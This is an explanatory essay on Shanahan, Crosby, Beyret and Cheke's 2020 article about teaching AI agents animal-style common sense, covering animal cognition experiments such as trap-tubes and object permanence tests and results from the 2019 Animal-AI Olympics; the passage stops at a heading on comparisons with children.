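# "Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals" (Shanahan, Crosby, Beyret and Cheke, 2020)

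## What does the paper claim, and why does it start from animals?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* is an opinion article published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in November 2020. It concerns common sense in machines, the everyday knowledge that a dropped cup falls or that a ball behind the sofa is still there. People use this knowledge without effort, but AI researchers have long struggled to reproduce it. Its authors, Murray Shanahan, Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Lucy Cheke, argue that human common sense rests on a grasp of objects, space and causality that many other animals share. They want AI researchers to train agents (systems that perceive an environment and act in it) to acquire this grasp in simulated worlds, and to test the agents with experiments from research on animals. The article contains no new experiment.

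Shanahan worked at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, and at Imperial College London. Crosby was at Imperial, Beyret was at DeepMind, and Cheke is a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre with a base in Cambridge, paid for part of the work. Cheke directs the centre's Kinds of Intelligence programme, according to the OECD's *Lucy Cheke* speaker page, and she and Crosby both give the centre as their address in a chapter, written with Halina, on the basic common sense skills that AI would need in the workplace. Beyret and Crosby had also helped to build the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena for animal-style tests. It was first released in 2019, according to *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), so the article recommends a line of work that its authors had already begun.

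The journal's next volume contains a one-page item with the same title by Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues (2021; volume 25, number 2, page 172). It is far too short to be a second article and may be a correction, but the catalogue of the National Library of the Netherlands does not label it as a correction, so its status is uncertain.

### Common sense as reasoning in sentences

There is no generally agreed definition of common sense. *AI with common sense*, a chapter on the history of the term, lists eight concepts of it. It traces them to Aristotle's idea of a faculty that integrates the senses, the "natural reasoning" of the Scottish Enlightenment, and Vico's idea of a community that shares moral judgments without reflecting on them. AI research has mostly treated common sense as reasoning in sentences.

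The computer scientist John McCarthy set that pattern in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper for a November 1958 symposium that was published in the proceedings in 1959. He wrote that a program has common sense if it works out unprompted "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows. His example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program holds sentences in a logical notation: the man is at the desk, the desk is at home, the car is at home, and home and the airport are both in the county. It also holds rules, such as that a man who is at his car can drive it between two places in the same drivable area. From sixteen such premises, the program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving will get him there, and the deduction ends in an instruction to start walking. The word "car" has no meaning for this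 program beyond the sentences that contain it. McCarthy chose to build "a system which reasons verbally" because, he wrote, language was the only known means of expressing abstractions.

Tests of common sense have taken the same approach. A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a pair of sentences that differ in one word and contain an ambiguous pronoun. Shanahan and colleagues give the example "The falling rock smashed the bottle because it was heavy", with "fragile" replacing "heavy" in the second sentence. "It" refers to the rock in the first sentence and the bottle in the second, and a reader needs to know something about falling and breaking to see why.

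Shanahan had worked in the logical tradition, and the article cites his 2004 attempt to formalise a benchmark problem in common sense reasoning. The 2020 article sets language aside, at least for a time. It uses "common sense" to mean a working grasp of everyday objects, space and causality that shows in behaviour and does not depend on words. This sense of the term also has an old precedent. Pedwell (2024), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Common Sense Learning*, describes Aristotle's common sense as the five senses working together to let humans and other animals tell objects apart.

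### The argument in steps

Reduced to its premises, the case for starting from animals looks like this:

1. Nobody can understand an everyday sentence without a grasp of objects, motion, space and causality.
2. This grasp comes before language, and human language rests on it.
3. Many animals have it to some degree, and they have no language.
4. The AI systems of 2020 lack it.
5. Deep reinforcement learning has produced agents that researchers can put through the kinds of test they give to animals.

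Shanahan et al. conclude that AI researchers can use methods from animal research to study and build this layer of common sense without language, and turn to language later.

The falling rock example also supports the first premise. To know what a rock is, one has to know what an object is. Knowing what falling is requires an understanding of motion and space, and connecting the fall to the smashed bottle requires an understanding of cause and effect. Shanahan and colleagues cite Kant and the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, and the premise is hard to dispute as long as "understand" means more than "give the right answer". A program might resolve the pronoun only because "heavy" appears near "rock" more often than near "bottle" in its training text. That possibility is a decent reason to want tests without words.

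The third premise is more contested than the article's brief treatment suggests. Shanahan and colleagues cite studies of orangutans, chimpanzees, rooks, crows, jays and cats, and claim only that animals show the capacities "to a greater or lesser degree". But the comparative psychologist Daniel Povinelli, looking back in 2020 on the experiments in his own book *Folk Physics*, concluded that the field's current methods cannot establish that animals have higher-order thinking, and that attempts to establish it with those methods end in circular arguments. If he is right, we can't tell from an animal's success on a physical puzzle whether it understands the physics. Part of the proposal for AI would still hold, because examples of clever nonverbal behaviour and careful test designs are useful whether or not the animals understand what they are doing, but the claim that animals and humans share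 one foundation would be harder to defend.

### Why deep reinforcement learning makes the comparison possible

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. At each moment the agent receives an input, such as a camera image, and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps inputs to actions. Some actions bring reward, which is a number. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward the agent can expect over time. In deep reinforcement learning, or deep RL, a neural network with many layers computes the policy. This lets the agent work from raw images, which was impractical before the mid-2010s.

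A model-free agent goes straight from input to action, without predicting what will happen. A model-based agent has, or learns, a transition model, which is a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns the next state and the reward. The agent can use this model to simulate actions without performing them, and so improve its policy or plan several steps ahead. Model-free learning produced many of the most impressive results of the time, but Shanahan and colleagues find models especially attractive because a good one applies widely. An agent that understands that a long, thin, rigid object can push food out of a narrow space can use a stick or a tube to do it, even if it has never encountered either. The models of 2020 fell well short of that. Given visual input, they typically predicted the next few frames pixel by pixel, and Shanahan and colleagues thought they would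 have to work at a more abstract level. The methods have since advanced, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) provides Dreamer-v3, a model-based algorithm that had achieved the best results of its time in the video game Minecraft.

Deep RL matters to the argument mainly because it can put an agent in a situation like an animal's. People who study animals can assume that their subject has a body, moves among objects in a three-dimensional space, and wants things, so it will do something. These assumptions do not hold for AI systems in general. An experimenter cannot put Siri in a maze or give Alexa a box with food inside. Robots have bodies, but most carry out fixed tasks in controlled settings, and a novel situation is more likely to make them stop or cause an accident than to produce interesting behaviour. A deep RL agent in a simulated 3D world, by contrast, sees the scene from its own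 position, moves, and pushes things around. In the Animal-AI Environment, it earns reward by touching green spheres, which then vanish as if eaten. The authors argue that an experimenter can present any cognitive challenge to such an agent as a problem of getting this one kind of "food". They acknowledge that animals also act from curiosity and other inner motives, and do not rule these out for agents.

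The comparison between animals and AI agents holds for how they are tested, but much less for how they acquire their abilities. The article attributes animals' common sense to both evolution and learning. An agent has no ancestors, so whatever evolution gave the crow has to come from the network's design or from training. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn against both overstating and understating the similarities between AI systems and animals, including humans.

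Deep RL also had known faults in 2020. Shanahan and his colleagues name three in DQN, the DeepMind system that had learned to play a suite of Atari video games, many of them at a superhuman level. DQN needed to play far more games than a person does to become competent. A change in background colour or object size that a human player would barely notice could disrupt a trained network's play. Nothing it learned on one game carried over to another, however similar. They say researchers had made progress on all three faults by 2020 but had fully solved none. They connect the faults to a lack of common sense. A person starting a new game already knows about objects, collisions and gravity, and so has much less to learn.

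### From objects to containers

Shanahan and colleagues begin their account of what an agent would have to grasp with perceiving an object *as* an object. They draw on the psychologist James Gibson's theory of affordances. An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a given creature. For example, a branch affords perching to a crow but not to a cow. Gibson held that we perceive affordances when we look at things, whereas orthodox psychology had said we perceive qualities. Shanahan and colleagues observe that even this radical view assumes an animal that already picks out objects. We can't assume this of an agent that learns from pixels. It may learn to get reward by exploiting regularities in the image, without treating the objects in its world as the solid and lasting things they are.

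Some affordances belong to objects simply because they are objects. If a thing takes up space and persists through time, a creature can push it, pick it up, drop it, or look behind it, under it and inside it. An animal that is aware of this does not have to rediscover it with each new object. Shanahan and colleagues would count it as evidence of this awareness if an animal, on first meeting an unfamiliar object, typically stared at it, approached it, and then looked behind it or pushed it. They require more than image segmentation, which divides a picture into regions that belong together. Segmentation can outline a cup without supplying the knowledge that the cup has a back and an inside, or that it still exists when it is shut in a cupboard.

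This rests on what the paper calls common sense objectivity, the understanding that the world exists independently of oneself and is laid out in space, with lasting objects that include one's own body. People and animals show this understanding in their behavior, without needing any philosophy. One hallmark is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Researchers test it by hiding a reward and, in harder versions, moving it while it stays hidden.

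The other foundation is the article's obstruction principle, that the surface of one solid object blocks the passage of another. A container's surfaces block the way of its contents, which keeps them in but also makes them hard to reach, as a squirrel finds with a hazelnut and a crow with a grub in tree bark. Containers are good for carrying things for the same reason, and the authors want an agent to understand that connection. An enclosure is a container with the animal itself as the contents. The authors leave open whether a dog in a moving car understands that the car is a container and that it is inside, but they want a trained agent to have this kind of understanding.

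The concept of support combines obstruction with a second principle, that things fall unless something stops them. It explains how tables, stairs and stacks of blocks work. Obstruction also explains how contact passes motion on, and so how tools work. A stick can push a piece of food because the two cannot pass through each other. Another concept is the path, based on the principle that a thing moving from one place to another normally goes through a continuous series of places between them.

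Shanahan and colleagues describe these concepts as a hierarchy of generality, with permanence and obstruction near the top and containers lower down. They don't derive the hierarchy formally, and it doesn't explain how any creature acquires the concepts. They point out that a squirrel may be expert with nutshells but have no concept of a container.

The list is also short, as Shanahan and his colleagues acknowledge. It covers solid objects but leaves out liquids, smoke and flames, sand and soil, soft things such as string, clothing and leaves, and empty spaces such as holes and doorways. It also omits psychological concepts, such as believing something or being unhappy, and social ones, such as giving something to someone. These omissions matter more than the missing liquids, because much of the common sense needed to understand language is about people. In Winograd's best-known sentence,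 councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" advocated violence, and working out who "they" are takes knowledge of people, not of solid objects. The article has only one sentence connecting solid objects to the rest of language, which draws on the idea in George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* that people extend physical concepts to abstract matters through analogy and metaphor.

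### Does what comes first have to be learned first?

The argument depends most on its second premise, which is also its weakest. The authors call these capacities "conceptually prior" to language, meaning that language depends on them. By the end of the article, they treat this as a claim about what must come first in time, writing that with the right architectures, environments and training in place, researchers "might at last be in a position to tackle language". But one concept can depend on another without having to be learned after it. Understanding "uncle" requires understanding "parent" and "brother", yet a child can pick up all three from the same conversations, in any order.

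The order of evolution also proves little. Animals had to learn about solid objects by encountering them, because for most of the history of life there was nothing to read. A machine that trains on text is in a different position, since the people who wrote the text already had the concepts and left traces of them in it. McCarthy had proposed the opposite order, writing that to learn something, a program "must first be capable of being told it". DQN learned its Atari games without anyone telling it how to play, which is a reason to be wary of claims about what must come first in AI.

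*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) supports Shanahan and colleagues' description of humans, in which language builds on models of the world that people acquire by interacting with it. It describes the training of generative AI as reversing this order. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) describes a machine that follows the human order. Its model learned only from random physical exploration, without language, and its internal representations came to encode direction and position. Across 20 training checkpoints, this spatial structure tended to become clearer as the model's prediction error fell (a correlation of −0.61). This shows that grounding can come first in a machine, but not that it must. On that second question, evidence from models trained on text poses a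 difficulty for Shanahan and colleagues.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews some of that evidence. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a geometry that matches human colour perception. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, the language model whose common sense the 2020 article had questioned, a few examples of direction words in a grid written out as text. GPT-3 then handled direction words that were not in the examples, even when the experimenters rotated the whole grid, but it failed when they scrambled the mapping between words and directions. It had evidently learned some of the structure of space from text. It is less clear how far such structure goes, and the same review describes "Potemkin understanding", in which a model correctly defines, say, an ABAB rhyme scheme and then misapplies it in ways that no one who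 could define it would.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound without a body. It cites systems that have learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual input alone. It concedes that this is extremely inefficient compared with learning with a body, and that a body may be the only practical way. On that view, the case for teaching a machine animal common sense before language rests on efficiency. That order could be good advice for building an agent that has to act among objects, but still be wrong as a rule about what a machine needs before it can use language.

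## How would one train an agent for common sense and tell whether it has it?

An agent that has practised a task for long enough will usually do it well, so its score is weak evidence of what it has learned. It may have learned that food behind a wall is still there, or only that a certain patch of brown pixels tends to come before reward. Shanahan and colleagues therefore give very little weight to success on trained tasks. They test for understanding with transfer tasks, which differ from everything in training but which a subject with the right concept can solve. An agent that relies on surface regularities should fail these tasks, while one with the concept should succeed on the first try or within a few. They do not count success that requires further training.

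The rule comes from animal research, where the psychologist Sara Shettleworth asks for "immediate accurate performance in a novel situation" as evidence of object permanence. If an agent trained to find food under red cups then passed a test with blue boxes, Shanahan and colleagues would find the result unconvincing, because researchers designed the animal tests to reveal abilities an animal already had, not to teach them. They would be more impressed by an agent that trained on quite different tasks with hidden objects and then passed a standard animal test without practice.

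### Rooks and the trap-tube

The paper's model case is the trap-tube, a transparent horizontal tube with food and a trap inside. If the animal moves the food in the wrong direction, the food falls into the trap and is lost. Early versions had a single trap, and only a minority of the capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees that tried them succeeded, even after dozens of trials. When experimenters turned the tube over so that the trap did nothing, the animals still avoided it, as if they were following a mindless rule. But Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, point out that an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap, so this behavior is weak evidence of such a rule.

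Amanda Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton had already reported a better test in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006). Their tube had two traps, and the rook pulled the food towards one or the other. The working trap had a black disc sealing its bottom, so it held any food that fell in. The other trap was a decoy. In Design A, a black disc covered the top of the decoy, and the food slid across. In Design B, the decoy had no disc, and the food fell through to where the bird could reach it. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap, in 30 to 140 trials, and all seven then solved the other design at once.

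A bird could manage this much by avoiding any trap with a black disc at the bottom. Designs C and D removed that shortcut. Both contained only the two former decoys, and a change in the surroundings made one of them trap the food. In C, bungs closed the ends of the tube, so the bird had to pull the food away from the black disc and let it fall through the open hole. In D, the tube lay on the shelf, so food that fell into the hole got stuck, and the bird had to pull it towards the disc. Each of the seven birds had twenty trials on each design. Six did no better than chance on either, and one female, Guillem, solved both.

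Shanahan and colleagues write only that some of the subjects passed the transfer condition, but the result depended heavily on one bird, Guillem. Seed, Tebbich and colleagues called her success "suggestive evidence" of sophisticated physical cognition, but acknowledged that she might have abstracted a rule without understanding any unobservable forces.

Results also vary considerably with the transfer task. When eight chimpanzees tried a box version of the four designs, one passed both C and D. Yet the experienced chimpanzees quickly solved a new apparatus of a different size, shape, colour and material, while only one of a group of newcomers solved it within 150 trials. In another experiment that Seed and colleagues describe, chimpanzees had to rake in food without dragging it into a trap. When they had to choose between two rakes already in place, they performed at chance over the first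 ten trials. When they had a single rake and could place it themselves, 80% got it right on the first trial. An agent's failure on an animal test should also be interpreted cautiously, since it may result from awkward controls rather than a missing concept.

### Four ways to look for food under a cup

Psychologists use an easier and a harder test of object permanence. In the easier one, called visible displacement, the subject watches someone hide food. In the harder one, called invisible displacement, the hidden food then moves. Shanahan and colleagues describe a version of the second test with three containers, in which the experimenter puts food in one, swaps it with an empty one in full view, and lets the subject choose. In an older version, which goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, the experimenter moves the food inside a small cup, secretly tips it out at a hiding place, and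 then shows that the cup is empty.

Four hypothetical subjects face three large cups and look for food in different ways. A guesser picks at random. A place-searcher goes to the spot where it last saw the food. A cup-follower watches the cup the food went into. A food-tracker works out where the food itself must be.

| Subject | Food under a cup that stays put | Swap of the baited cup with an empty one | Food tipped out of a small cup under a large one |
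|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | right 1 time in 3 | right 1 time in 3 | right 1 time in 3 |
| Place-searcher | right | wrong | wrong |
| Cup-follower | right | right | wrong (goes to the empty small cup) |
| Food-tracker | right | right | right |

Luck is the easiest of these explanations to exclude. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing right four times in a row is (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, or about 1.2%, so an animal that gets four different arrangements right at the first attempt probably did not guess. The evidence is weaker if a laboratory trains many agents and reports the best one. Among twenty guessers, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 1 − (80/81)²⁰, or about 22%.

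The cup-follower is harder to rule out, because it passes every swap without needing to remember that there is food in the cup. Shanahan and colleagues take success on a swap to suggest that the subject understands both that the food still exists and what constrains its hidden path. A swap alone is not enough evidence for that conclusion, so a careful tester would add the small-cup version.

Even the small-cup version allows shortcuts, such as searching wherever the experimenter's hand went last. Cornero and Clayton (2024), in *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)*, tried to exclude these with a rook called Leo. When the experimenter passed the small cup behind a barrier and then showed him that the worm was still under it, he ignored the barrier. When she left the worm behind the barrier but did not show him the empty cup, he checked the cup first and then the barrier, as a bird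 tracking the food would. Another rook, Fry, passed the same test with one barrier but then got only 9 of 30 cup-swap trials right, about chance level. With one barrier, a bird that finds the cup empty has only one other place to look, so it may pass without tracking the food.

### How many animals pass?

The claim that many animals have these abilities is well supported for visible displacement. Schaffer, Widdig and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of object permanence, short-term spatial memory, causality, understanding of object properties*, tested 26 goats, llamas, guanacos, zebras and rhinos. The animals found food they had seen an experimenter hide, even after a 60-second delay. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* lists similar results for primates, birds, marine mammals, dogs and cats. Close relatives can differ, though. Blinov, Perepelkina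 and Poletaeva (2026), in *Object Permanence Cognitive Task Solution Using Wild Rodents*, found that wood mice and field mice solved the hardest trials of their test, while most bank voles did not. A place-searcher also passes visible displacement, so these results do not show that the animals think of the food as still existing.

Evidence on invisible displacement is weaker. In *Horses Solve Visible but Not Invisible Displacement Tasks in an Object Permanence Paradigm*, Trösch, Flamand and colleagues (2020) first tested 16 ponies with buckets. The ponies beat chance when the buckets stayed put (62% correct with two, 49% with three), but not when the experimenter swapped two buckets (56%). Three ponies went on to a second, easier experiment, which used two cups and moved only one of them. One pony, Ukraine, was right on 23 of 24 trials when the food was in the moving cup, and on 9 of 12 when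 the empty cup moved. Trösch and colleagues suggest that she had learned to choose whichever cup moved, but that rule would have given her 0 out of 12 when the empty cup moved, not 9. Their explanation for another pony, Uppsala, fits better. She seems to have chosen the cup nearest to where the food had been, because she did well except when both cups were equally far from that spot. The study gives no good evidence that horses can track hidden movement, but it doesn't rule it out.

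In *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks*, Yao and Garcia-Pelegrin (2024) report that three of six birds passed the small-cup test, including a version in which the small cup makes two stops. To pass, a bird had to get at least 10 of 12 trials right in one session, and it had up to ten sessions. On the one-stop version, only one bird beat chance in its first session, and the other two successful birds needed three and five sessions. By the standard Shanahan and colleagues set for agents, only the first of these birds passed, because the other two learned the task over several sessions. All three then scored 11 or 12 out of 12 in their first session with two stops. This looks like transfer, but the food was always under the last cup visited, so a bird that had learned to choose that cup would have done just as well.

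Results from apes can be uneven too. In *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, the bonobo Kanzi pointed to the right hidden object on 31 of 60 trials after the objects had moved out of sight, where guessing would give 20. On the supposedly easier task without the movement, he chose correctly on only 25, which was not reliably better than chance. Yao and Garcia-Pelegrin count great apes and most of the parrots and corvids (the crow family) tested so far among the species that pass invisible displacement. That list is much shorter than the one for visible displacement, and for many species the evidence comes from a few individuals.

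### Nuts, parrots and sliding cups

It is similarly hard to tell whether an animal understands containers. A squirrel's skill with nuts is weak evidence, because it could come from instinct, trial and error, or both. Keas, parrots from New Zealand, offer better evidence because they are good at getting food out of unfamiliar objects, both in laboratories and in towns. Shanahan and colleagues still do not think this is enough, because man-made objects have cracks, seams and holes, as natural ones do, and a bird that habitually pokes at these would often find food without any concept of a container.

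Neither case involves using containers to carry things. An experiment by Martin-Ordas and Call, which Seed and colleagues describe, comes close to testing that in apes. Two upturned cups stood on a platform between two holes, one open and one with a transparent plastic cover. Behind a screen, the experimenter put food under one cup, then removed the screen and slid each cup across the hole next to it. An upturned cup carries food along a solid surface but loses it over an open hole, so any food still on the platform had to be in the cup that had crossed the covered hole. The apes chose that cup more often than chance, starting with the first trial. They did not do so when both holes had covers, so smell or hints from the experimenter were not guiding them. They also did no better than chance when the experimenter opened one hole only after the cups had crossed, although the final scene looked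 the same, so they were not just avoiding cups next to an open hole.

### What the agent would train on

Shanahan and colleagues describe four ways to train an agent. In the single-task setting, the agent plays one game repeatedly. It has to start from scratch to learn another, and it loses the old skill. In the multitask setting, it learns many tasks together. The software typically stores pieces of experience from the different tasks in a replay buffer and feeds them to the learning algorithm in random order. In the sequential setting, the agent learns one task after another without starting afresh, and has to stay good at all of them. This is the hardest setting to get right, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys skill at earlier ones. In the fourth setting, there are no tasks, and the agent collects as much reward as it can over one long life.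 This is the closest to an animal's situation, and Shanahan et al. think it is arguably the most promising setting for common sense. The agent's life can still follow a curriculum, so that it becomes good at simple problems before it meets complex ones.

To teach an agent the concept of a container, Shanahan and colleagues propose training it on a large and varied suite of tasks, with shells to crack, lids to unscrew or lever off, and packets to tear open. Physics engines in 2020 could simulate such things, but nobody had yet used worlds that rich to train agents at scale. The experimenters would hold back other tasks for testing, which should differ from the training tasks in as many ways as possible except the concept itself. Shanahan and colleagues admit that it was "far from clear" whether any existing architecture could learn such an abstract concept this way.

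Training on many tasks has a precedent in animal research. *Structure learning in action* recounts how Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems in which one of two objects always brought a reward. At first the monkeys needed many trials for each new pair of objects, but later they were right more than 95% of the time on the second trial. It is encouraging for the proposal that they learned from varied problems to solve new ones almost at once. They did so by learning a rule that fit Harlow's problems, which was to stick with the first choice if it brought a reward and otherwise switch. An agent trained on hundreds of hiding games could likewise learn the habits of the people who designed them, and would then pass a new hiding game within a few trials. This is a good reason to take the final test from outside the family of training tasks.

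Shanahan and colleagues use the term "transfer gap" for the distance between what an agent has trained on and what it can cope with afterwards. They list measuring it among their open problems, and nobody could give a number for it. Counting visible differences would not work, because repainting the whole trap-tube would change almost every pixel but leave the problem the same, while plugging its ends would change very little of the image and reverse the right answer. A useful measure would have to count the differences that matter to the solution, and one would need an account of the concept being tested to identify them.

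### Could association explain it all?

Lind and Vinken argued in 2021 that a model of associative learning can solve many of the standard tests of animal intelligence. If so, a subject can pass them without understanding anything. Lind had earlier applied this kind of model to planning in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). In the model he used, each behaviour takes an animal from one state of the world to another. Some states, such as eating, have a fixed value, and the animal comes to value other states by learning what they lead to. His simulated learners reproduced the main patterns from one planning experiment with orangutans and bonobos and another with ravens. This is awkward for the AI proposal in particular, because model-free reinforcement learning also works by attaching value to situations and actions, which makes its agents associative learners by construction.

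Seed and colleagues replied with an experiment in which twelve chimpanzees and bonobos chose between two strings with food tied to the far ends, one whole and one with a gap. Eight of the apes learned to pull the whole string. In another version, the experimenters hid the middle of the strings under a lid and stuck a whole string and a broken one on top, directly above the matching real ones. The visual cue was nearly the same and following it earned the same reward, but no ape solved this version in 100 trials. An animal that simply learns which sight goes with reward should have solved both.

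That result is evidence against simple association, but not against every kind of associative learning. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, the philosopher Marta Halina considers a more powerful learner, which constantly predicts what it will sense and learns most from errors that prove reliable. Solid things always block other solid things, while the colours of barriers vary, so this learner should pick up solidity quickly and arbitrary markings slowly. It would struggle with stickers on a lid, but it could do what Guillem did. Halina would rather researchers stopped treating association as the default that every other explanation has to beat than devised more tests to exclude this learner. She also wants them to study the pattern of a subject's errors, biases and limits instead of whether it passes.

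There is also a logical reply. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes the psychologist Gordon Gallup's point that producing a behaviour in one species by reinforcement does not show that it arose that way in another. Likewise, a simulation shows that association could be enough, not that the apes relied on it. But the same article also finds virtually no evidence that pigeons, monkeys and chimpanzees solve complex tasks in different ways, so Gallup's point gives less support than it seems to for the view that the apes used more than association.

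The objection matters less to someone building agents than to a psychologist. Shanahan and colleagues put "understanding" in quotation marks and tie it to performance on transfer tasks, so an associative learner that passed a wide enough range of them would be the agent they wanted. Such an agent might still fail in situations nobody has tested, and Halina's advice to study errors is useful for that problem.

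### What if object permanence is inborn?

The other objection concerns training. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers that displayed a virtual world. For four days, each of eight chicks saw one moving object and nothing that could hide it, so they had never seen one thing hide another before the test. Chicks imprint on such an object and try to stay close to it. Then two screens rose from the floor, and the object either moved behind one of them or vanished when a screen slid in front of it and carried it off to the side. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object when the object had moved, and seven did when the screen had moved.

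A second experiment raised four chicks in a world where an object always reappeared from behind the screen that had hidden it, and four in a world where it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen. The second group saw only these teleportations, thousands of them. In the test, all eight chicks waited by the screen where the object had disappeared. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. But a chick that simply searched where it last saw the object would also have waited there, so this experiment shows that the behavior resists contrary experience more clearly than it shows a belief about hidden objects. The sliding screen in the first experiment is better evidence of such a belief, although a chick could pass that test by following the screen.

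If this is right, a newborn animal has something that an untrained network lacks, and no curriculum modelled on an animal's life will supply it. Training would have to provide what animals get from evolution as well as what they learn when young. Shanahan and colleagues can accept this, since they ask for "the right architecture" as well as the right training, and leave open how to build a sense of an independent world into an agent.

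What designers should build depends on how the chick gets its head start. Wood and colleagues point to waves of activity that sweep across the retina before birth or hatching. These waves hold together and move along continuous paths, much as objects do, and in simulations they have given networks a head start on visual tasks. An AI laboratory could copy this by adding a stage of artificial training before the agent enters its world. Steven Byrnes, in the blog post *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, suggests that the behaviour may instead come from a fixed brainstem routine that tracks where something worth approaching was last seen. If so, designers would have to program or evolve such a routine, since the chick doesn't learn it.

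Experience still matters to some extent. According to Wood and colleagues, chicks that grow up with objects that visibly jump about develop impaired object permanence. People appear to be more flexible than the chicks in the teleporting world. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, a little contrary evidence on a screen was enough to change people's predictions. An agent that has to work in video games with portals as well as in rooms with cupboards would need some of that flexibility.

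## How have agents done on tests taken from animal research?

Shanahan, Crosby, Beyret and Cheke ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held in the Animal-AI Environment, in 2019 with José Hernández-Orallo and Marta Halina. Their 2020 article includes a picture of the arena as one of two examples of a suitable world for agents. The entrants trained their agents before the article appeared, so the competition doesn't test its advice, but it does show roughly where deep RL stood when the article was written.

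### The arena and what it leaves out

The arena is a fenced square 40 units across. In the version described in the first paper, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the agent is a ball that sees through one camera and senses its own speed. At each step it can move forward, backward or not at all, and turn left, right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. Touching a green ball earns reward and ends the episode. A yellow ball also earns reward, but the episode continues if there is more food. Red balls and red zones reduce the agent's reward and end the episode, and orange zones reduce it for as long as the agent stays in them. The agent also loses 1/T of a point at every step, where T is the number of steps allowed, so it loses one point if it uses the whole episode. This penalty motivates the agent to look for food, as hunger does for animals in a laboratory.

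Experimenters build tests from walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks, and can simulate darkness by replacing the camera image with black. These parts suit tests of several ideas in the article, including object permanence, support, obstruction and paths. Some tests are versions of Edward Thorndike's escape boxes, in which an animal has to get out of an enclosure to reach food.

Containers are a bigger problem because the agent can push things by moving into them but cannot grip them, so it cannot pick anything up, drop it or carry it. The arena also has none of the shells, lids and packets that Shanahan and colleagues wanted agents to practise on. Agents in their other example, DeepMind's Playroom, can pick things up, but they earn reward by following instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers had wanted to postpone.

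The 2019 tests also had no experimenter who could swap two cups halfway through, because only the physics and the agent's own moves could change the scene once a test began. Instead, food could roll away in the dark, which likewise makes the agent work out where something went while it was out of sight.

### The 2019 competition

The testbed has 300 tasks in ten levels, with three slight variants of each task. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports that 60 teams worked on their agents for four months without seeing these tasks. The teams had the arena and all its objects, and could build any training tasks they liked. *Animal olympics results*, a page from GoodAI, a company that supported the competition, reports over 60 entries and says entrants could see their agents' scores by category during the competition. That feedback let teams keep whatever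 raised their scores, but the competition was still a much stricter test than the usual one, in which an agent trains and is scored on the same game.

The organisers' results page for the Animal-AI Olympics has a table with the best score for each type of task. The table shows one type from each of the first five levels, and each of the last five levels is a single type.

| Level | What it tests | Best result in 2019 |
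|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reaching food in an open arena | 9 of 9 (food straight ahead) |
| 2. Preferences | Choosing the better reward | 16 of 30 (waiting for a larger reward) |
| 3. Static obstacles | Getting round, over or out of things | 9 of 18 (escape boxes) |
| 4. Avoidance | Reaching food past harmful zones | 18 of 24 (orange zones) |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Inferring where food must be | 7 of 27 (ruling out places) |
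| 6. Generalisation | Earlier tasks with changed colours or shapes | 49 of 90 |
| 7. Internal modelling | Earlier tasks with the lights going out | 52 of 90 |
| 8. Object permanence | Food that moves out of sight | 23 of 90 |
| 9. Numerosity | Choosing the place with the most food | 45 of 90 |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Using pushable objects as tools | 10 of 90 |

Denys Makoviichuk's entry, Trrrrr, won the competition. It had the best scores on levels 6 and 7, on waiting for a larger reward, on detours (12 of 36) and on radial mazes (16 of 27), whose arms spread out from a centre. The second-placed entry, ironbar, did best on object permanence. The ten best teams averaged only 9% on object permanence and 2% on tool use.

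Trrrrr learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a model-free method. One part of its network processed the images, and another retained information from earlier moments. Makoviichuk built training arenas by hand, trained the agent, watched how it behaved on his own tests, and then changed the arenas, the algorithm or the rewards. For example, he gave the agent a small reward for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps. This was a sensible way to win, but it meant that some of the agent's apparent knowledge of ramps came from Makoviichuk.

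Crosby and colleagues also ran a simple hand-written program, which compared the colours in the left and right halves of the image and steered towards food and away from danger. As expected, it scored zero on detours and object permanence. But it passed 41.1% of the numerosity tests, while the entries that beat it overall averaged 40.7%. An agent could evidently get close to the best numerosity score of 50% without doing anything much like counting.

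The program also beat the average of those entries on support and gravity, 40.7% to 30.6%. Many of the trained agents did not react to food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. Shanahan and colleagues had warned about a very similar reliance on regularities in the image.

### Against children aged 6 to 10

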